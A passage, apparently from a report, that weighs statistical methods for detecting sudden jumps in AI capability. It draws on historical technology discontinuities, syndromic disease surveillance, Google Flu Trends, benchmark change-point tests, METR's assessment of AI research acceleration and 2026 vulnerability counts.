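The rate of one jump a year was an assumption. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) is the most extensive attempt to count jumps in the history of technology. It measures a jump as the number of years the gain would have taken at the previous rate, minus the number it actually took. If a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in 5, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

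The researchers examined 38 trends, from bridge spans to explosives. How many jumps they found depends on the definition:

| Definition of a jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years of progress at once | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| At least 10 years, and a clear break from the past trend | 20 | 16 |
| At least 100 years, and a clear break | 14 | 12 |

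The choice of baseline matters as much as the cutoff. The tonnage of British warships shows eleven jumps of more than ten years' progress when measured against linear or exponential growth, but none when measured against a hyperbolic curve.

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its rates are a loose upper bound for similar trends. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. For comparison, it assumes that a third of these would count as large and clear on closer study, which would be 8% of technologies, against 32% of trends in the AI Impacts data.

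Under the strictest definition, AI Impacts found about 0.001 jumps per trend per year. An agency monitoring 20 such trends would see one about every 50 years. If it counted everything in the first row of the table, and the yearly rate rose in proportion, it would see one about every eight years. The rate can also be measured per new data point, and 1.4% of those were large, clear jumps. If AI developers set 20 new records a year, that would mean a jump every three or four years. This is probably too high, because when records come often, each one is less likely to represent a century of progress.

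These definitions are also too strict for the purpose. The study included two AI trends, the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition, which included AlexNet, the 2012 program that helped start the deep learning boom. Neither trend had a jump of even ten years' progress. An agency would want to know about much smaller jumps, because in a field that moves as fast as AI, two years of progress in one month could be an emergency.

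The historical cases also include lasting changes in growth rate, which this count of sudden jumps doesn't capture. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year until around the time of a discovery in 1987, and then by 5.7 kelvin a year.

Recent AI history suggests a higher rate. Three candidate jumps are the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, a change that observers date to December 2025, and the April 2026 gains in cyber capability. If all three count, the rate from January 2024 through November 2026 was about one a year. With only three events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one every five years to three a year, and it doesn't account for disputes over whether each candidate qualifies.

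Much of this is open to dispute. Reasoning models were a new kind of product, but people may have adopted them gradually, in which case deployed capability rose without a sudden step. The cyber gains matter much more to an agency that monitors intrusions than to one that monitors jobs. People also picked all three examples in hindsight because they were notable, which tends to inflate the estimated rate.

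The weekly detector gives very different results across this range:

| Base rate of jumps | Alarms that are real | Alarms that are real after an independent second check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 a year | 49% | 94% |
| 1 a year | 24% | 83% |
| 1 in 5 years | 6% | 50% |
| 1 in 50 years | 0.6% | 9% |

An agency can't choose a sensible threshold until it has decided what counts as a jump. With a narrow definition, alarms are easier to interpret, but nearly all of them are false.

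### Setting the threshold by cost

How sure an agency needs to be depends on what it will do. Let *P* be the probability that a jump has occurred, *F* the cost of responding when it has not, and *D* the cost of waiting another week when it has. Responding now has an expected loss of (1 − P) × F, and waiting has one of P × D. Responding is better when

*P > F / (F + D).*

Suppose a week's delay in responding to a real jump costs $500,000, and having an analyst investigate an alarm for a few days costs $5,000. The analyst should investigate whenever the probability that the jump is real exceeds 1%. Mistakenly issuing a public warning or restricting a model costs far more. If that cost is $2 million, the probability has to exceed 80% to justify either step.

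By this rule, a single alarm that is 24% likely to be real justifies an analyst's time but not a restriction. Even the 20-stream alert, which is 3% likely to be real, is worth investigating, although 33 false alerts a year would cost about $165,000. An alarm confirmed by an independent source is 83% likely to be real, which barely justifies the restriction. If the confirming source has correlated errors, the probability is only 39%, which is too low to justify it.

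The same costs determine where to put the threshold on a single stream. Suppose the weekly measurement follows a normal distribution, and a jump raises it by 2.5 standard deviations, which gives the sensitivity of 80% at a false alarm rate of 5%. The yearly loss is then the cost of the false alarms plus one week's delay for a jump that the detector misses in its first week:

| Alarm limit, in standard deviations above the baseline | False alarms per year | Jumps detected in the first week | Yearly loss if the response is an analyst's look | Yearly loss if the response is a restriction |
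|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.1 | 93% | $75,000 | $16.2 million |
| 1.64 | 2.6 | 80% | $113,000 | $5.2 million |
| 3.4 | 0.02 | 18% | $410,000 | $444,000 |

The best alarm threshold is about 1.0 for the analyst and about 3.4 for the restriction. Using one threshold for both would be expensive, so it makes sense to have a low one for starting an investigation and a much higher one for public action. Even at its best threshold, a restriction based on one week of data from one stream is hardly better than always waiting a week, which would lose $500,000. The main chance of improving on that is to use more evidence.

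Real values for F and D are hard to find. D depends on what people could do with an extra week of warning. For norovirus, health departments can do little beyond advising people to wash their hands and keep sick children at home, so detecting it earlier doesn't help much. F includes the damage to trust, since people who have heard several false warnings may ignore the next one.

Westchester County, New York, provides a real figure for a response to alarms that takes little staff time. The county, with about 920,000 residents, started syndromic surveillance of emergency departments in January 2003. *Should We Be Worried?*, by Terry, Ostrowsky and Huang, describes the first nine months, in which the system produced 59 signals. A doctor and an epidemiologist reviewed the list of patients behind each signal, usually in about 15 minutes, and nurses telephoned hospitals when something looked odd.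 The work took nine employees about three hours a week in total, or roughly two hours per signal.

None of the 59 led to an event that ordinary surveillance would have missed. Some false signals had simple, fixable causes. The program looked for patients with fever by searching complaints for terms such as "hot" and "temp", which also matched "gunshot" and "attempted suicide". Some hospitals also recorded symptoms that patients didn't have, in entries such as "denies fever". Terry and colleagues judged the workload reasonable for a local health department.

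If each signal takes two hours to investigate, an agency can use a low threshold. An AI alarm would probably take longer, because the analyst would have nothing like a patient list to read and no obvious equivalent of a hospital to call. If staff time is the limit, an agency can also rank the week's most unusual changes and investigate as many as it has time for, instead of setting a threshold.

### Measured performance

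Published figures on syndromic surveillance are hard to compare because they measure different things. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* defines sensitivity as the share of outbreak days with an alarm, and separately measures the share of outbreaks with at least one alarm. A system that raises an alarm on one day of each ten-day outbreak scores 10% on the first measure and 100% on the second.

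Getsova and Rangelova (2026), in *Syndromic Surveillance*, average several studies of emergency departments and get a sensitivity of 47% and a specificity of 92%. Their average lead time across data sources is 5.75 days. They offer these numbers only as illustrations, and the averages mix different units. One study measured how well diagnosis codes identified individual patients with respiratory illness, which is a different task from detecting an outbreak.

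Many evaluations don't report sensitivity, specificity or positive predictive value. *Utility of emergency call centre, dispatch and ambulance data for syndromic surveillance* found 12 studies that aimed to detect outbreaks or unusual changes, and only two reported any of these measures. One of the two, which covered ambulance calls in New York that might indicate influenza-like illness, reported a sensitivity of 58% and a positive predictive value of 22%.

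*Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks* (Santos-Silva, Florentino and colleagues, 2025) tested the EARS methods C1 and C2 on weekly clinic visits in 5,570 Brazilian municipalities between October 2022 and March 2024. It compared the warnings with official outbreaks, which it defined as more than 100 reported dengue cases per 100,000 residents over eight weeks.

| Method (12-week baseline) | Nominal false alarm rate | Outbreaks detected | Outbreaks with a warning by the week of official detection | Warnings that matched an outbreak |
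|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | 0.1% | 76.6% | 57.2% | 36.5% |
| C2 | 5% | 81.7% | 65.2% | 33.5% |
| C2 | 10% | 82.9% | 67.2% | 32.9% |
| C1 | 0.1% | 76.0% | 57.3% | 35.7% |
| C1 | 10% | 84.1% | 67.8% | 32.6% |

The nominal false alarm rate varies by a factor of 100, but the share of correct warnings barely changes, so ordinary chance variation can't be the main source of the unmatched warnings. Some were probably real rises in visits that stayed below the official definition, or that doctors never reported as dengue. With the strictest C2 setting, warnings came before official detection in 48.5% of outbreaks.

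Dengue outbreaks were also common in this period, with about 57% of municipalities having at least one in 17 months. Even so, only about a third of warnings matched an outbreak. A system meant to detect one jump in AI capability a year would start from a much lower base rate.

Zhang (2026), in *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention*, finds a similar average of 36% across many surveillance systems (confidence interval 14% to 66%). The average means little because the systems and diseases differ so much. In a study of Yemen's electronic disease warning system, 95.3% of alerts were correct, compared with 5.6% in a study of community reporting of Ebola in Sierra Leone.

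The best recent results are for seasonal outbreaks. *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* (Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues, 2026) combined Google searches with official data on influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) in all 50 US states. The system ran in real time from August 2024 through the following season, which provides stronger evidence than a test on old data. It detected 98% of outbreak onsets, about five weeks ahead on average, and more than 82% of its warnings were correct. But these diseases return every winter, so the system only had to predict when an outbreak would start, and it had many past seasons to learn from.

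Model releases might play a similar role for AI. Suppose the one jump a year always falls within four weeks after one of four major releases. About half of the alarms from the detector in the first example would then be real during those 16 weeks, compared with 24% over the whole year. The agency could raise its threshold for the rest of the year, but it would then be less likely to notice a jump that came from a secret model, a stolen copy or a better way of using an old model.

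An alarm system saves time only if it gives a warning before the standard statistics rise detectably. *Early Detection Intervals for Evaluating Event-Based Surveillance System* (Shen, AbdelMalik and colleagues, 2026) estimated when the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus reached each of 117 countries and when reported cases there began to rise detectably. The median gap was 28 days. For AI, the corresponding gap runs from the first use of a new capability to a detectable rise in the standard statistics.

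### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began estimating influenza activity from searches. It had compared 50 million common search queries with official data on doctor visits from 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google's estimates with official records over ten seasons.

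Google's flu model explained 91% of the variation in national data for the years used to build it, but only 64% once it was running on new data. For New York, the figure fell from 89% to 3%. When the 2009 influenza pandemic reached the United States that spring, the model estimated only 3% of the actual excess illness and so missed the first wave.

Google then rebuilt the model with data from the first 20 weeks of the pandemic. In hindsight, the new version reproduced 94% of the excess in the spring wave, but it erred in the opposite direction in the 2012–13 season, overstating the national excess 2.7-fold. It also put the start of that season's epidemic eight weeks too early and the peak three weeks too late.

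*The Parable of Google Flu* notes that Google's flu model was predicting more than twice the official proportion of doctor visits for flu-like illness, the figure it was built to predict. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. Projecting forward from three-week-old official data would have been more accurate. The review *Social media* reports that Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015, and attributes the overestimates partly to news coverage that prompted people to search.

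Changes to Google's search engine may also have contributed. In 2011 and 2012 Google began suggesting related searches and showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms, which could increase flu searches without an increase in flu. AI data are at least as unstable. A company can change its product, price or reporting form at any time, and the result would look like a change in the world under a model fitted to last year's data.

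An AI system should have to be more accurate than a simple forecast based on the latest official figures, when both are tested on data that arrived after its designers fixed the model. Google Flu Trends would have failed this test early on.

### Tracking known events and ruling others out

Defenders of syndromic surveillance reply that early detection is only one of its uses. Connecticut doesn't require doctors to report norovirus, so the state follows it mainly through emergency department visits. *Evaluation Of The Connecticut Hospital Emergency Department Syndromic Surveillance System* (2022) calls the system critical for monitoring stomach illness in the community, although the system's counts moved in the opposite direction to illness from bacteria such as salmonella.

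New York's record looks better if expected seasonal outbreaks count as real events. Of the city's 236 alarms for stomach illness, 73 came during the yearly waves of norovirus and rotavirus, so about 31% were correct by that standard. If the events must be unexpected, the 2003 blackout was the only success.

Tracking is easier than detection because the base rate no longer matters. After a major AI release, officials already know that something has happened and want to know how far the effects have spread. A noisy count can help with that even if it would be useless as an alarm.

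A detector can also reassure officials when it raises no alarm. During the anthrax attacks of 2001 and the Republican convention of 2004, New York's system gave officials evidence that the number of people seeking emergency care was not unusual. With the detector from the first example, a week without an alarm is 20% likely if a jump has occurred and 95% likely if it has not, so by Bayes' rule it divides the odds of a jump by almost five. In an ordinary week this lowers the probability from 1.9% to 0.4%, which hardly affects any decision. But if a rumor has led officials to put the probability at 30%, one week without an alarm lowers it to about 8%.

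A week without an alarm is evidence against a jump only if the jump would have affected the data. If the detector's sensitivity is 30% instead of 80%, such a week lowers the probability of a jump only from 30% to 24%. New York's system missed all 49 known outbreaks, so the absence of an alarm was almost no evidence against an outbreak at one school, though it was good evidence against a citywide epidemic.

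## Capability benchmarks as a direct comparison

Researchers can run benchmarks on a public AI model within days of its release, while indirect signals such as fraud reports and job statistics reflect the model only after people have used it. An indirect signal is therefore useful if it shows a jump in capability before benchmark scores do, or shows one that they miss.

A lasting change in the pace of progress is harder to see in benchmark scores than a single record-setting model, because it takes several models to tell a faster trend from one good release. Since late 2025, several groups have searched benchmark data for such changes.

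### One scale for 38 benchmarks

Most benchmarks are informative for only a year or two. The models of 2019 would score zero on the hardest current tests, and current models get nearly everything right on the tests of 2019. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one long series. They gave each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assumed that

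*score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).*

The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 3, a model half a unit more capable scores 82%, and a model half a unit less capable scores 18%.

The data consist of 1,324 scores from 179 models, each tested on at least four of the benchmarks. A least-squares fit finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the scores. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves every prediction unchanged, so the researchers fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at zero. They also fixed its slope at one. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

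On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 2.65. The capability of the best available models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Epoch AI, the research institute where three of the five authors work, publishes a continuously updated version of the scale, in different units, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

A single number hides differences between skills. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than the fit predicts on a coding benchmark and lower on one that uses images. New data can also change the estimated capabilities of old models, so a fair test of a detector needs archived versions of the estimates, as it does with incident databases.

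### Simulated accelerations

Ho and colleagues also built a detector for changes of pace. It fits two straight lines to the capabilities of the leading models, one before a breakpoint and one after, using the breakpoint that gives the best fit. If the second slope is more than twice the first, the detector reports an acceleration.

The method was tested on artificial data in which progress suddenly became two, four or eight times as fast. Each simulated model took a random quarter of 30 simulated benchmarks. When all models sped up and noise was moderate, the detector found a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise affected detection time most. Raising it from half the moderate level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration made little difference.

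When there was no acceleration, the detector gave a false alarm in 38% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the data. If a doubling of pace is 10% likely beforehand and the detector catches every real one, then by Bayes' rule only about 23% of its alarms would be real.

The fast detection and the false alarms probably both occur because a slope estimated from a few recent models varies so much that it can pass the threshold soon after a real change, or without one. At 0.55 units a year, three months at double the pace would put the best models 0.14 units above the old trend. That is the difference between GPT-5 and o3, OpenAI's leading model from four months earlier, so one strong release at the end of the series can look like a doubling of pace.

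Companies could also raise the estimate by training for the tests. The same study found that estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which major AI companies had reported results than on benchmarks for which they had not. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is nearly as large as the effect of three months at double the pace.

Ho and colleagues call their detector ad hoc and recommend it only for prompting further investigation. They suggest using methods from sequential testing, the field that CUSUM comes from, which let the user set the false alarm rate in advance. In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) reports false-positive rates of only 5–15% for a detector of a different kind of acceleration, but tested it only on simulated data.

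### A near miss at 1.95

On the real data, the detector placed a breakpoint in April 2024, when the rate of progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The new rate was 1.95 times the old one, below the threshold of 2, so the change did not count as an acceleration.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four public measures of AI capability. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. On three of the measures, the results strongly favored acceleration over a single straight line. The best description was one line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models had a one-time gain and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

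The fourth measure, from a set of machine learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI also cautions that the other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train on the results.

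The detector's threshold of 2 was a poor choice for finding a doubling of pace. If the pace doubles and the estimates scatter evenly around 2, that threshold misses half of all doublings, however much data there is. The threshold has to be between 1 and 2 to catch most of them. But lowering it would raise the false alarm rate, which is already 38%, so the detector would first need data with less noise.

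The ratio also needs an error range, which Ho and colleagues don't give. If the range runs from 1.5 to 2.5, then 1.95 and 2.05 are practically the same result, so it makes no sense to respond to one and ignore the other.

The breakpoint's date may also be misleading. The first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024, five months after the breakpoint. Two lines that have to meet can't represent a one-time gain directly. They fit it best by starting the steeper line earlier, so a gain in September could produce a breakpoint in spring and lead an investigator who trusted the date to examine the wrong models.

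### A break on one measure and none on another

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) searches more carefully for a break. It measures how well AI models design experiments. The model being tested plans experiments for one of eight AI research tasks and interprets the results. A second model, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each run gets 40 hours on one chip.

The main score is the compute multiplier, which compares how much computing time the model and the best human expert need to reach the same result. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model 10, the multiplier is 2. A second score, the performance multiplier, compares their final results regardless of the time taken.

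Jaffe and Sherburn looked for a break with a Chow test, which asks whether two separate lines fit the data much better than one. If R² is the share of variation that a fit explains, and *n* is the number of models, the test statistic is

*F = [(R² of two lines − R² of one line) / 2] / [(1 − R² of two lines) / (n − 4)].*

They computed F for a break at each model release date that had at least three models on each side, and kept the largest value. For the compute multiplier, adding the break raised R² from 0.82 to 0.96. With 17 leading models, these rounded figures give an F of about 23, but the exact value was 26.5.

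To account for having searched many dates, the researchers generated 3,000 artificial series without a break and ran the whole search on each, a correction similar to the one used in scan statistics. Fewer than one in 1,000 of these series produced an F as high as the real data did.

The best estimate for the date of the break is December 11, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Before then, the compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months, and afterwards every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The date is less certain than the break itself. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled tasks and runs, the break fell on that date 48% of the time and otherwise usually on a nearby release.

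The performance multiplier showed no significant break. Its largest F statistic was 7.2, and a value at least that high would occur by chance 12% of the time if there were no break. A single trend that doubles every 14.6 months fits reasonably well. A smaller break is still possible, because the interval for the doubling time is wide, from 8.4 to 29.8 months.

Both scores come from the same runs, so the choice of unit accounts for much of the disagreement:

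| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | 2.30 | 1.14 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, final results improved threefold and the compute multiplier rose about tenfold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, results improved 1.6-fold while the compute multiplier rose eightfold. This is probably because scores climb slowly late in a run, so a model slightly better than the expert can pass the expert's final score many hours earlier. The hours saved matter to someone forecasting the speed of AI research, but not to someone who only needs a good final result. A monitoring agency would have to choose its measure before looking at the data, or raise its threshold to allow for trying both.

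Jaffe and Sherburn also plotted the compute multiplier against ECI instead of time. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2 and with every 4.6 points afterwards. Skill at designing experiments began to improve faster relative to general capability, so an agency that monitored only ECI could have missed much of the change.

The break would have been hard to identify as it happened. The first three leading models in the new period, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had compute multipliers of 0.28, 0.40 and 0.21. These are higher than the 0.12 of Opus 4.5, the last model before the break, but they don't show faster growth. The faster growth became clear only with later models, and the slow trend before the break is based on only six models.

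### A CUSUM on overlapping data

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses principal component analysis to measure how much of the variation in scores on four benchmarks a single common factor can explain. Krakauer recalculated this share after adding each model in order of release. It peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%.

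He tested for a change point with a retrospective form of CUSUM, which sums how far each value in the completed series is from the overall average. The largest excursion came in early 2024. He compared it with 10,000 random reorderings of the series and reported a p-value of 0.004. A second measure, the strength of the first factor relative to the next one, gave a p-value below 0.001.

These p-values are much less convincing than they look. Each value in the series uses all the models behind the previous value plus one more, so neighboring values are almost the same by construction. In a running average of independent numbers, for example, the average of the first 10 has a correlation of 0.95 with the average of the first 11. Such a series drifts smoothly even when nothing has changed. Shuffling its values removes that smoothness, so an ordinary drift looks unusual by comparison.

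Krakauer points out this overlap and acknowledges that the test can't distinguish a sudden change from a gradual trend, which is a serious problem when nearly every new model is better than the last. A better test would simulate models that improve steadily, add them one at a time in the same way, and check how often the CUSUM reaches the observed value.

Even a real change in the correlations between benchmarks need not mean a jump in capability. Once most models score near 100% on an old benchmark, the remaining differences are largely noise, and the benchmark's correlation with others falls. For surveillance, Krakauer's analysis is mainly useful for checking indexes such as ECI. If the common factor explains less of the variation in scores, a single index will miss more of what new models can do.

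### One exponential or several S-curves

All these tests compare progress with a straight line or a constant doubling time. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) disputes that baseline, using a measure from the nonprofit evaluator METR called the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's original study found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

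In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted a single S-curve to 15 leading models released through November 2025. Its inflection point, after which growth slows, was June 6, 2025. They also modeled the time horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for basic ability and one for reasoning, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. A series of overlapping S-curves can look exponential for years, as one technology takes over from another, and then level off when no new one arrives.

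The single S-curve fits the past data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But this comparison favors the S-curve, because its authors chose it to minimize that error, while METR fitted the logarithm of the time horizon. The S-curve's authors acknowledge this, and say they meant to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to make their own forecast.

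Time horizons for later models rule out the single S-curve. A formula from Ho and colleagues converts capability into time horizons, and gives about 1.8 hours for o3 (April 2025) and 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025). The June 2025 inflection point lies between them, and an S-curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the ceiling should be between 3.6 and 6 hours. METR's estimates were 6.6 hours for GPT-5.2 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR had meanwhile changed its set of tasks, which may explain part of the gap but hardly a doubling.

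Those two models don't rule out the two-S-curve version, since its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026. The evidence since then doesn't suggest a plateau. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported continued fast progress among public models in November, and the compute multiplier in Jaffe and Sherburn was still rising with the newest models. Neither result directly tests the forecast, which concerned time horizons.

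Adding a third or fourth S-curve could make the theory fit the data, but if the number of curves is unlimited, the theory fits almost any history and helps little with forecasting. If the theory is right, accelerations are a normal part of progress, because each new S-curve begins with one, and each eventually fades. An alarm that correctly detects a jump could therefore still be a poor basis for predicting the following year.

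Time horizons have also become harder to estimate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR's January 2026 update increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. When a model succeeds on about half of 31 tasks, chance alone gives its success rate a standard error of 9 percentage points, so a real improvement from 50% to 60% would be hard to distinguish from luck.

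### METR's estimate from inside Anthropic

METR had better data for its next study. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its staff worked at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

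Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress since October 2025, measured on Anthropic's own version of ECI, was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

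The earlier period in this comparison began in March 2024, around the breakpoint that Ho and colleagues found, so the new acceleration would come on top of the old one. If both estimates are right and the two indexes are comparable, the leading models as a group were improving about 2.7 times as fast in 2026 as before spring 2024 (1.95 × 1.4).

METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, but called this a very uncertain guess. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. He also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted over half the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

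Anthropic had already come close to a threshold of 2. In August, the public version of its report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version said it was plausible that the company had exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

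A rule based on probability would keep such small differences from deciding the response. METR's later estimate of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, implies roughly a 40% chance that the true factor is above 2. Under the example costs in the discussion of alarm thresholds, that is far more than enough to justify an investigation but too little to justify restricting a model. Moving the estimate from 1.97 to 2.03 would change that probability only slightly, so it should have little effect on the response.

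### What outsiders could have seen

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that METR's result "seems like what has been obviously happening". But the public evidence before November 2026 was mixed, and the formal tests came late:

| Evidence | Start of the change | Publication | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakpoint in the index of 38 benchmarks | April 2024 | December 2025 | 20 months |
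| Faster progress of reasoning models on three public measures | September 2024 | April 2026 | 19 months |
| Break in skill at designing experiments | December 2025 | October 2026 | 10 months |
| METR's estimate from Anthropic's internal data | After October 2025 | November 2026 | 12 months |

These gaps overstate how long detection has to take, because nobody was running the tests continuously. As Ho and colleagues mention, METR's original 2025 time-horizon study had already suggested that the doubling time might have fallen from seven months to four in 2024.

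A continuous test of public scores would still have taken months to detect the second acceleration. The 1.4-fold increase in the rate of progress across all developers is probably the closest to what an outsider could have measured. If the earlier rate was 0.69 units a year, that increase would put the best models 0.14 units above the old trend after six months. This is again the difference between o3 and GPT-5, so a cautious analyst would have waited for more models. By this estimate, the earliest reasonable alarm would have come in the spring or summer of 2026.

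Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were each contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. An outsider could take the figure as a sign of acceleration but could not derive a rate of progress from it.

Insiders did not have a very long lead. Anthropic had the figures behind the 1.97 by August, and Jaffe and Sherburn published their break in October, using models that anyone could pay to use. However, their test required 24 human experts, at an average cost of $9,123 per attempt.

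An indirect signal has to appear within about six months of a change in the pace of progress to be faster than a well-run public benchmark series. The benchmark will nearly always be first to detect a single much better model, provided that outsiders can test the model and the benchmark covers the right skill.

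## Cyber-incident and vulnerability data

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said the model could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access only to selected partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Most outsiders could not test the model, so the flaws that software makers published were one of the few signs they had of what it could do.

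These flaws go into a catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each one a number. Most entries also have a severity score from 0 to 10, where 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or more is critical. Below, "severe" means high or critical. Because the catalogue is public and the announcement date is known, the months around April 2026 are a good test of whether an indirect signal can reveal a jump in capability.

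### Severe flaws at 21 organizations

Epoch AI counts the severe CVEs published by 21 organizations with widely used software, such as Microsoft, Apple and Linux, to exclude less reputable submitters. According to its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

In early July, Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) put the June figure at about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before the announcement. A later Epoch AI update raised the June figure to about 1,550 but lowered the multiple to just over 3. Late severity ratings and corrections had increased some 2025 counts, raising the old record from about 440 to about 490. The threshold for an alarm rule such as "three times the previous record" would therefore depend on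 when the analyst looked up the record. July's total was around 2,500, five times the revised record.

Poleg, in *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors*, separately counted severe CVEs for 20 of the same organizations and found 2,363 in July 2026, compared with 433 a year earlier. Critical CVEs rose from 63 to 703. Poleg used the vendors' own severity ratings because the US government's National Vulnerability Database rates roughly the same number of flaws each month, however many arrive. A count based on the database's ratings would have hidden much of the rise.

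### When a CUSUM would have raised an alarm

The monthly table in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) covers all reporting organizations, not only the 21, and is detailed enough for a simple CUSUM. Severe CVEs averaged 1,634 a month in 2025, with a standard deviation of 260. A Poisson process with that mean would have a standard deviation of 40, so a detector that assumes Poisson counts would raise frequent false alarms.

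A CUSUM for normally distributed data, tuned to detect a rise of one standard deviation, is more suitable. Each month it takes the count's distance above the baseline in standard deviations, subtracts one half, and adds the result to a running total. With an alarm threshold of 4.79, the natural logarithm of 120, false alarms will be at least ten years apart on average if the months are independent and the baseline is right.

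| Month of 2026 | Severe CVEs | Above the 2025 average | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2,035 | 25% | 1.0 |
| February | 1,905 | 17% | 1.6 |
| March | 2,926 | 79% | 6.1 (alarm) |
| April | 2,561 | 57% | |
| May | 3,247 | 99% | |
| June | 4,125 | 152% | |
| July | 5,421 | 232% | |
| August | 7,045 | 331% | |
| September | 7,748 | 374% | |
| October | 8,492 | 420% | |
| November | 7,995 | 389% | |

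The March figures were complete on April 1, so the alarm would have come six days before the announcement. This apparent success for early warning is doubtful for several reasons.

First, the result depends on the baseline. The number of severe CVEs grew by 12% from 2024 to 2025. If the baseline grows at that pace, the sum at the end of March is 4.73, just below the threshold, and the alarm comes at the end of April instead. Both baselines are reasonable, and the data available on April 1 would not have shown which one to use.

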